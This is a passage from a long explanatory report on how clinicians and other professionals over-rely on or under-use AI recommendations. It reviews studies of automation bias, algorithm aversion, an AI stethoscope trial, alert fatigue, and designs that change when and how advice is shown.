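*Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information received. A person who sees "40%" before making her own estimate tends to end up closer to 40 than she otherwise would, even if she thinks she has started afresh. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming a judgement. In the farming trial, too, the agent usually gave its recommendation before the analyst had taken a position.

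In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI's answer influenced experts in pathology. They asked 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then saw the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

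The researchers modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate.

A weight *w* of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its estimate. When Rosbach and colleagues fitted the two weights separately, they found a weight of 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the expert's own.

A compromise of this kind can change a patient's treatment even when the expert doesn't accept the AI's figure outright. One common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If an expert correctly estimates 20% and the AI's figure is 40%, giving that figure a weight of 0.44 raises her estimate to about 29%, which is above the minimum. The laboratory then tests a sample with too few tumour cells and may miss a mutation that matters for treatment.

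Giving the AI nearly half the weight can be reasonable, because averaging the estimates of two independent advisers is a sound policy when they are about equally good. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images. The experts gave its estimate less weight when it was worse than their own, so they could partly tell good advice from bad, but the bad advice still influenced them.

The figure of 0.44 probably also overstates the AI's influence, because the experiment had no second round without AI. Experts who looked at the same image again would change some of their estimates anyway, and their new estimates would tend to agree with the AI's even if they had never seen the AI's, because both depend on the true percentage.

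Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts crossed the 25% line to the AI's side, which happened in 67 of the 560 assessments with AI. In 29 of these, the expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one. In the other 38, the expert moved from the correct side to the wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Those 38 cases are 7% of the 560 assessments, a figure the study calls the "automation bias rate".

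The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right and cases where the expert's first answer was wrong, and this kind of error was impossible in both. Experts must therefore have changed more than 7% of their right first answers when the AI's advice was wrong. But some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary variation between two readings two weeks apart.

The AI still reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% line, the switches did slightly more harm than good, which a laboratory that looked only at the average error would have missed.

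Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The experts did rely more on the AI when they were short of time, and this increase was statistically significant. Their average error in the harmful cases was also larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but the cases were so few and varied that this difference could be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a countdown is an imperfect imitation of a long list of patients.

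### Advice can shape the evidence that would disprove it

People might learn to distrust a bad system if they saw the results of following it, but in most workplaces they rarely do. A radiologist who clears a woman with cancer on the software's advice may find out only if told, perhaps a year or more later.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians immediate feedback in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, but it didn't solve the problem. For each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, the physicians decided whether to give a treatment and then saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the treatment and half less sensitive, but both groups responded to it identically.

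In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the treatment's true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they were treated, so its true effectiveness was zero. The recovery figures in the table are those expected from the average treatment rates.

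| Experiment and AI's label | Patients given the treatment | Expected recovery, treated and untreated together | Physicians' rating of effectiveness | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 89% | 65% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, less sensitive | 56% | 48% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 78% | 70% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, less sensitive | 37% | 70% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the AI look right. The physicians treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so more of those patients recovered. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, instead of looking at the overall results.

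The second experiment can't have misled the physicians in the same way, because overall recovery was equal. But the average physician saw about 16 patients in the highly sensitive group recover after treatment and only about eight in the other group. A physician who remembered these recoveries without considering how many patients would have recovered anyway would have believed that the label was accurate and that the useless drug worked. Physicians who treated more patients tended to rate the drug as more effective, although Vinas and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove the cause.

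The physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients and didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors also learn to follow established classification systems unless they have strong reasons not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't completely separate bias from sensible deference. Sensible deference explains the treatment decisions better than it explains the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing whether 60 patients recovered.

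In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability predicted how far they followed the labels. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among internet volunteers, without explicitly attributing the labels to an AI. The cause may therefore be the label itself, regardless of its source.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

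The same doubt applies to a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

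Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The mean score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

The mean covers all six cases, so it understates how much the errors lowered scores on the three cases that contained them. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, it must have scored about 62% on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who saw the errors was presumably larger still.

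Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in a reply that wrong information from any source would have the same effect. A physician who receives a confident but mistaken opinion from a specialist may also be misled, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial can't be used to test this objection, because its registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists only two groups, both with ChatGPT. No group received the same errors from a human source, and none worked without advice.

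A trial with four groups could settle the matter. Physicians would receive either sound or flawed advice, and the screen would attribute it either to ChatGPT or to a human specialist. The wording would be identical under both names. The part of the harm that comes from the advice being a machine's is then

(score with sound AI advice − score with flawed AI advice) − (score with sound human advice − score with flawed human advice).

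If flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points whether it was attributed to the AI or to the specialist, the difference between the two drops would be zero, and the original trial would have measured a general tendency to accept plausible mistakes. If it lowered scores by 14 points when attributed to the AI and by six when attributed to the specialist, eight points would be specific to the AI. Detecting a difference between two drops takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large difference between two groups, so 44 physicians would be far too few. A fifth group without advice would show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none.

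On the first comparison, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was AI or human. That favours Zwaan and colleagues, but equal acceptance of advice in general doesn't show that people are equally good at spotting an AI's errors and a colleague's. On the second comparison, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below its baseline. Bad advice appears to do real harm, but the study doesn't show that the harm depends on the advice coming from an AI.

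A patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if a human colleague would have been as persuasive as the AI. But the choice of remedy depends partly on whether staff are swayed by AI in particular or by advice from any source. Teaching them to distrust machines won't help much if they tend to accept any fluent and plausible opinion.

### What training, warnings and nudges achieve

In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, physicians with 20 hours of training were still susceptible to planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot with second-year medical students, the students still did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence after an introductory lecture on AI's capabilities and limits.

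Knowing the job seems to protect people from accepting wrong recommendations more than knowing about AI does. Experienced readers were better at resisting wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment, and experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, more advanced residents had less than a tenth the odds of showing automation bias, although only 20 residents took part. None of these studies directly compared clinical experience with AI training. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced people may reject accurate advice as well as inaccurate advice.

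Vinas suggests another kind of training, in critical thinking. She told Digital Health Insights that it has reduced the causal illusion, the mistaken belief that a treatment caused a recovery. Such training fits the error her physicians made, because it would teach them to ask what happened to untreated patients, though they might not keep asking in a busy clinic.

A general warning, such as a notice that the AI can make mistakes, doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong, so it may just make people more reluctant to change their minds. In the 1,000-case example, the AI led the radiologist to correct 68 wrong answers and to abandon 20 right ones. If a warning halved both numbers, her score would drop from 748 to 724, even though she accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI. A warning that halved only the harmful switches would raise her score to 758.

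A useful warning therefore has to be specific to the case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 physicians trained to use AI and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. The warning was a *nudge*, a change in how a choice appears that leaves people free to choose as they like. It consisted of a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a confidence rating with a coloured light.

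The system averaged the confidence ratings that three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, gave the recommendation. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for the trial, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, and the method would be inexpensive to use. But the score combines the flawed and sound cases, so it doesn't show whether the lights also led physicians to reject good advice. The trial tested the notice and the lights together, so the lights alone might account for the whole improvement.

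The lights also do more than nudge, because they give the physician a second opinion from other models. If those models recognised the planted errors, a red light was almost a direct warning that the advice was wrong. Naturally occurring errors may be harder for them to recognise. GPT-5.1 was rating a recommendation from its own product line, so it could miss a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, and other models with similar training could miss it too. The method needs a test on such mistakes. If it passes, a hospital could also use low ratings to send cases to someone who hasn't seen the advice.

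### Signs of over-reliance in daily work

A supervisor cannot tell whether staff over-rely on the AI from a high acceptance rate or from how confident they are. The pathology experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more heavily in the cases where they felt most confident. Other signs are more informative, though each may have a cause other than over-reliance.

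| What the supervisor sees | Why it may point to over-reliance | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer accepts wrong recommendations almost as often as right ones | She isn't telling them apart | Nothing in the file would have revealed the errors |
| She often accepts before she has opened the evidence | She isn't checking | She knows the case already |
| She accepts more when the queue is long | She is saving effort | Busy days bring more routine cases |
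| She makes the AI's mistakes when she sees its answers, but not when she works without them | The advice is causing her errors | The sample is small |
| The AI's accuracy has dropped and nobody has reported it | Staff aren't noticing the pattern | The drop affects cases that few of them see |

Detecting the first sign requires knowing the correct answers, which often arrive late or never. Neely suggests planting known errors among the recommendations and measuring how often reviewers catch them, as a more direct check. The supervisor must ensure that no planted error reaches a patient or claimant. She should also record how the same reviewers treat sound recommendations, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

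A test with only a few planted errors gives a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 12 of 20, her measured rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. That is enough to show that some errors are getting through, but not enough to rank her against a colleague who caught 14. A supervisor will usually learn more by pooling the whole team's results and looking at which kinds of error the team misses.

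The heart-sound trial suggests that the supervisor should also track the AI's accuracy herself, because staff may not report a decline. A reviewer who sees 30 cases a day might see two extra errors without suspecting a decline. Across 50 reviewers, that would be 100 extra errors a day, which would be hard to miss in the combined records.

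## Why good recommendations go unused

Under-reliance and under-use both waste good recommendations, but they need different remedies. Suppose two clinics each see 1,000 patients and have the same software, which would make the right recommendation for 800 patients at each clinic.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom staff consult the software | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right recommendations that staff see | 80 | 800 |
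| Right recommendations that staff reject | 8 (10%) | 400 (50%) |
| Right recommendations that staff accept | 72 | 400 |

At Clinic A, 720 right recommendations never reach anybody. The clinic seems to use the software better because its staff reject only one in ten of the right recommendations they see, but persuading them to accept every one would mean only eight more were accepted.

### A stethoscope that most practices stopped using

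The clearest field evidence on under-use comes from British general practice. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI stethoscope that the doctor holds against the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sound and electrical activity. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no results for a heart that pumps too weakly (a common form of heart failure), the irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease. The doctor decides whether to order further tests.

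The researchers randomly assigned 96 practices, with 701,933 patients, to receive AI-enabled stethoscopes and training, and 109 practices, with 851,242 patients, to carry on as usual. After 12 months they compared new diagnoses of heart failure among all registered patients, whether or not anyone had used the device on them. The equipped practices diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so having the device did not significantly change detection. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports no significant rise in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease either.

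Over the year, 972 clinicians used the device for 12,725 examinations, about 13 each. After 12 months, 70% of the equipped practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* from the British Heart Foundation, which part-funded the trial.

The staff's reasons were practical. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, quotes one of the trial's leaders as saying that the device added steps to routine care and didn't connect well with electronic health records. Under the trial's protocol (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), clinicians had to install an app on their own phones and pair it with the practice's stethoscopes. The plan included one training session, and clinicians could choose whether to use the device.

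The protocol also included an alarm for when average use fell below five recordings a month per practice. The average over the whole year was about 11 examinations a month, above that threshold. But a few keen practices can keep an average up while most of the others stop, so counting the practices that fell below five a month would have been more informative.

The trial's leaders blame the disappointing result mainly on low use, but that may not fully explain it. In calculating how many practices they needed, they assumed about 6,000 eligible patients in each group, and doctors in the equipped practices did roughly twice that many examinations.

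### What the examined patients can and cannot show

The results look much better for the patients whom doctors examined with the device. They were 2.33 times as likely as similar patients in the other practices to be diagnosed with heart failure (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. News outlets reported these ratios in 2025, before the full results were published.

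StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), a post by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, explains why they are weaker evidence. Practices got the device at random, but doctors chose which patients to use it on. A doctor would naturally use it on someone whose heart already worried her, and she might have sent that patient for tests anyway. The researchers compared these patients with similar ones, but they could match them only on what was in the records, which usually don't include a doctor's hunch. They could also link only about half of the examined patients to their records.

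In the randomised comparison, the upper end of the confidence interval is a 2% rise in diagnoses. That puts a rough upper limit on the benefit of about 26 diagnoses beyond the 1,300 or so that the equipped practices would otherwise have made. The device would probably have produced more than that if it had doubled detection among more than 12,000 people, many of them breathless or with swollen legs. Some of the apparent benefit therefore seems to come from how doctors chose patients for the device.

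The ratios also don't show what full use would have achieved. Doctors who examined everyone would reach many patients at lower risk, and a larger share of the positive results among those patients would be false alarms. Even in the trial, two thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure didn't have it, according to the British Heart Foundation. Three follow-ups for each real case may be worthwhile when the disease is serious and the next step is a blood test, but most flags still give the doctor extra work without finding heart failure. A commenter on StatsChat adds that the device's sensitivity in the trial was only 20% to 40%, so an all-clear wasn't very reassuring. Some of the practices that stopped using the device may have been right to do so.

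### Rejecting advice because it comes from an AI

People who do look at a recommendation may give it less weight because a machine produced it. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested this with 372 Danish primary care physicians, who judged written cases of possible urinary infection before and after receiving a test result. Some received an AI prediction and others the result of a dipstick test, which they use all the time. The two were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI.

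About a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. Their clinics used less technology in general, but these physicians resembled the others in clinical practice and prescribing, so there is little sign that they were worse doctors. Persuading them to use the AI might not have helped patients, because the physicians who did use it treated positive and negative results as equally informative when they were not, and its predictions led to more antibiotic prescriptions.

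Overconfidence, as well as distrust of the machine, can leave good recommendations unused. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they overrated their own judgement. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians who saw an AI's advice left their own plan unchanged in 22.1% of primary care cases and 7.5% of specialist cases. The difference could be due to overconfidence in their own field or to better first plans there.

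### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than the alternative. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Their participants watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither, then chose whose forecasts to rely on for later tasks. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were much less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person.

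Participants in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) relied more on advice from an algorithm than on the same advice from people, which seems to contradict the aversion study. But Logg and colleagues point out that the aversion study is about what people do after they see an algorithm err, although others often cite it as evidence about how much people use algorithms in general. Hospital staff could show both reactions, first welcoming new software and then dropping it after a memorable mistake.

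Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) offer one reason mistakes do so much damage. In seven studies, they found that consumers avoid algorithms partly because they assume algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their errors. Showing participants that an algorithm does learn reduced this aversion. A hospital should claim that its algorithm learns only if this is true of the version it has installed, because many medical systems don't change between updates.

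Two further conditions help predict which reaction will prevail. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable people would think AI was at each task and how much the task seemed to need personal treatment. People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than a person and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, as in forecasting sales. This suggests that a child-protection worker would resist AI recommendations more than a clerk who checks invoices would, however accurate their software.

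Consumers' aversion to AI is small on average. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes and found an aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the context and was changing fast. Consumers choosing a product differ greatly from professionals responsible for a patient, so an organisation can't use this figure to predict how averse its own staff will be.

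### Teachers who distrusted an AI and still deferred to it

An experiment with graders shows how badly stated attitudes can predict behaviour. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers graded a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so anyone could work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The 5 was labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI. Both the label and the direction of the error were assigned at random.

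| The suggested mark of 5 was | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. Adjusted for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the error that remained by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. The label made no significant difference to lenient marks. The effect on harsh marks is modest, since teachers undid roughly half of the three-point error under either label. But it would matter to students near a pass mark.

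The same teachers were unenthusiastic about letting AI grade, averaging −1.03 on a willingness scale from −5 to +5. One of the researchers said the teachers' distrust hadn't made them more vigilant (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

Goulas and colleagues think that strictness made the AI look competent. This is plausible but hard to confirm from their data, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their marks, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's. Each teacher also graded just one exercise, with the correct answers visible, so the experiment can't show how they would treat an AI after using it for a term.

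An organisation should therefore examine strict and lenient recommendations from the same system separately. Staff may readily accept an AI's refusals but question its approvals, or the reverse. The bail judges, unlike the teachers, often overrode the harsher recommendations.

### When overriding is the right response

Hospitals have decades of experience with ignored advice. Their prescribing software interrupts doctors with alerts about doses, allergies and drug interactions. Many of these alerts use fixed rules rather than AI, but the doctor still decides whether to follow them. *Alert fatigue* sets in when people see so many alerts that they stop paying attention.

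*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites research in which doctors overrode a median of 87% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% depending on the health system. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives recent figures from one specialist hospital, which sorts its alerts into three levels.

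| Level of alert | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Overall, about two thirds of the flagged prescriptions went ahead, but that figure hides a large difference between types of alert. The mandatory alerts worked by restricting the doctor's right to refuse, so their success doesn't show that doctors agreed with them. Mandatory alerts suit clear dangers, such as a drug that a patient must never have. The reminders caused 52,146 interruptions and had almost no effect.

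A high override rate can still be correct. The review of shared decision support describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and later inspection found 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden that 92% and acted on the other four or so per admission. A doctor who overrode 92% without reading them would have the same override rate but miss nearly all of those four.

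Some alerts go to the wrong person or appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a prompt about a new inpatient's usual medicines that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Overriding the prompt in that case should not count as resistance to technology. But dismissing useless alerts can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians then overlook true alerts too.

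### What helps

The stethoscope trial suggests that when people aren't using a tool, the first step should be to fit it into their existing work. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a trial that did this with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. The software analysed electrocardiograms, and clinicians received positive results by email with a report in the patient's record, so they didn't have to use a new device. Teams with the AI found a weak heart in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for the other teams. The two trials differ in software, patients and health system, so they can't prove that the easier workflow made the difference, but that is the lesson most likely to apply elsewhere.

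Using the tool on fewer people may also help. An expert interviewed by Hinze recommends using AI stethoscopes on patients at higher risk. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* describes a randomised trial in Nigeria where an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of a heart-muscle disease linked to pregnancy, compared with routine obstetric care. Staff there had a defined group of patients and a specific disease to look for.

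*Fewer and better alerts* are the obvious answer to alert fatigue. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission replaced its system with a more selective one that cut alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the new system better. Better acceptance doesn't necessarily mean fewer injured patients, so a hospital that removes alerts should check that it has kept the ones that matter.

*Letting people adjust the output* can persuade people who would otherwise refuse to use an algorithm. In later experiments, the psychologists who named algorithm aversion found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. A person with decision authority can already change anything, so for her this means making partial changes easy, such as editing a suggested dose instead of dismissing it. Some changes will make the answer worse, as most of the bail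 judges' overrides did, so an organisation should compare the adjusted answers with the originals before treating higher uptake as a success.

*Showing local accuracy* addresses under-reliance more directly. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people gave an AI's advice more weight the more accurate they believed it to be. But a general accuracy figure doesn't correct overconfidence. A doctor who thinks she is right 95% of the time has no reason to defer to software that is right 80% of the time. It would be more useful to tell her who was right when they disagreed. The radiologist in the 1,000-case example could have learned from her own records that the AI was right in two thirds of their disagreements.

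The progress reports planned for the stethoscope trial would have shown practices how many patients the device had flagged and how many of those they had referred or treated. The protocol's list of what the reports would contain doesn't include how many flagged patients turned out to have the disease, which is what a doubtful doctor would most want to know.

*Interaction Context is Key* pooled 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting, such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, had the largest effect, at 0.55. Such a message could just as easily increase reliance on bad advice, so it needs the same before-and-after check as any other change.

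### Finding the cause in the logs

An organisation can detect under-use from a usage log only if it also knows how many cases qualified. For the stethoscope, it would need to count all the patients who came in breathless, tired or with swollen legs, not just those examined. The tool's *coverage* is the share of qualifying cases in which staff consulted it. The switching rate then shows what people do with correct advice once they see it.

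| Pattern in the logs | Likely problem | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Low coverage among nearly all staff | The tool doesn't fit the work | Watch people use it and remove steps |
| A few people account for most of the use | Most staff have stopped, though the average looks fine | Interview both groups |
| Coverage drops soon after a well-known mistake | Algorithm aversion | Publish the tool's record on all cases, with the mistake included |
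| High coverage, but a low switching rate | Under-reliance | Show people who was right when they disagreed with the tool |
| Overrides cluster on one kind of alert or patient | The advice may be poor there | Have experts review a sample |

The reasons people give for an override matter as much as the rate. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode in 742 of 1,243 cases. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Postponing a decision for these reasons is often good medicine, but the hospital needs to find out whether the doctors later did what they said.

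Splitting the overrides by type of patient also helps explain them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts, with rates ranging from 4% in emergency care to 52% in family and internal medicine. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and about 4% for everyone else. Family doctors may therefore override more alerts because they see more patients who have taken these drugs, rather than because they are stubborn. Whether they were right to override is a medical question, because someone who has taken a painkiller without trouble may still be at risk from a longer course. An expert who reads 50 of those records could probably tell whether to retrain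 the doctors or rewrite the alert.

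## Choosing when and how to show the recommendation

A tool that fits into people's work can still lead to bad decisions if it shows its recommendation at the wrong moment or in a misleading form. Designers have to consider over-reliance and under-reliance separately, because a change that makes people resist wrong advice often makes them resist right advice too. Which effect matters more depends mainly on who is usually right when the person and the AI disagree.

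### At once, on request or after the person's own answer

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of timing in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. People recruited online judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer beside half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed the key for only 27% of those pairs. When they did, they followed the advice more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided the AI's mistakes but missed its correct answers, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Kokje and colleagues call this loss under-reliance, but much of it came from people not asking to see the advice.

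In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) measured "need for cognition" (how much people enjoy thinking hard). People who scored high were more than twice as eager to request optional advice as those who scored low. A hospital that offers advice only on request therefore can't assume that the staff who need it most will ask for it.

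In another face-matching experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's answer on screen from the start. For other pairs, they answered alone first. If the AI's answer differed from theirs, they then saw it and could change their minds. The table converts the published percentages into results per 1,000 pairs.

| | Advice at once | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the end | 923 | 932 |
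| Rejected right advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer without seeing it | 0 | 19 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance at the cost of more under-reliance. That describes the on-request experiment well, but the table suggests a different pattern when people answered first. They rejected less right advice, and slightly more of them ended up with the AI's wrong answer (28 against 21). The figure of 9 for accepting wrong advice after answering first can't be fairly compared with the 21, which includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. These figures are fragile because only three pairs in every 40 had wrong advice, and the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. The 93.2% accuracy is also not far enough above the AI's 92.5% to establish synergy.

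The order can also matter for experts. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and then revised them. In both groups, the system could also summarize where the physician and the AI agreed and differed.

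| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who saw the AI second | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI did much better on these cases than physicians working alone, so anchoring on its answer would usually have helped them, but seeing a weaker AI's answer first might do harm.

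Everett and colleagues scored the physicians' answers but didn't measure how much right and wrong advice each group accepted. The nearest evidence comes from the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's response. After they saw it, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Advice could lead physicians away from a better answer even when it was shown after they had answered.

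In the trial, the AI also seems to have anchored on the physician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician answered first and 3% of the time when the AI answered first. A physician might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A hospital could easily build the same problem into its own software. To avoid it, the software should complete and save its own analysis before it receives the physician's.

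People tend to welcome advice that agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations about mental-health patients more, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. If a psychologist and the AI make the same mistake, their agreement may make her more confident in it. Showing her the recommendation only when it differs from her judgement doesn't fully prevent this, because she will soon learn that no message means the AI agrees.

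### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs are meant to make people think before they can accept advice. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

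Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient. The first row is estimated from the other two.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
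| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing followed it in 48% of answers, compared with 64% when the advice appeared at once. But people without AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, perhaps because people with forcing also seem to have missed more of the AI's right answers (first row). The experiment found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so a designer can't use it to choose among them.

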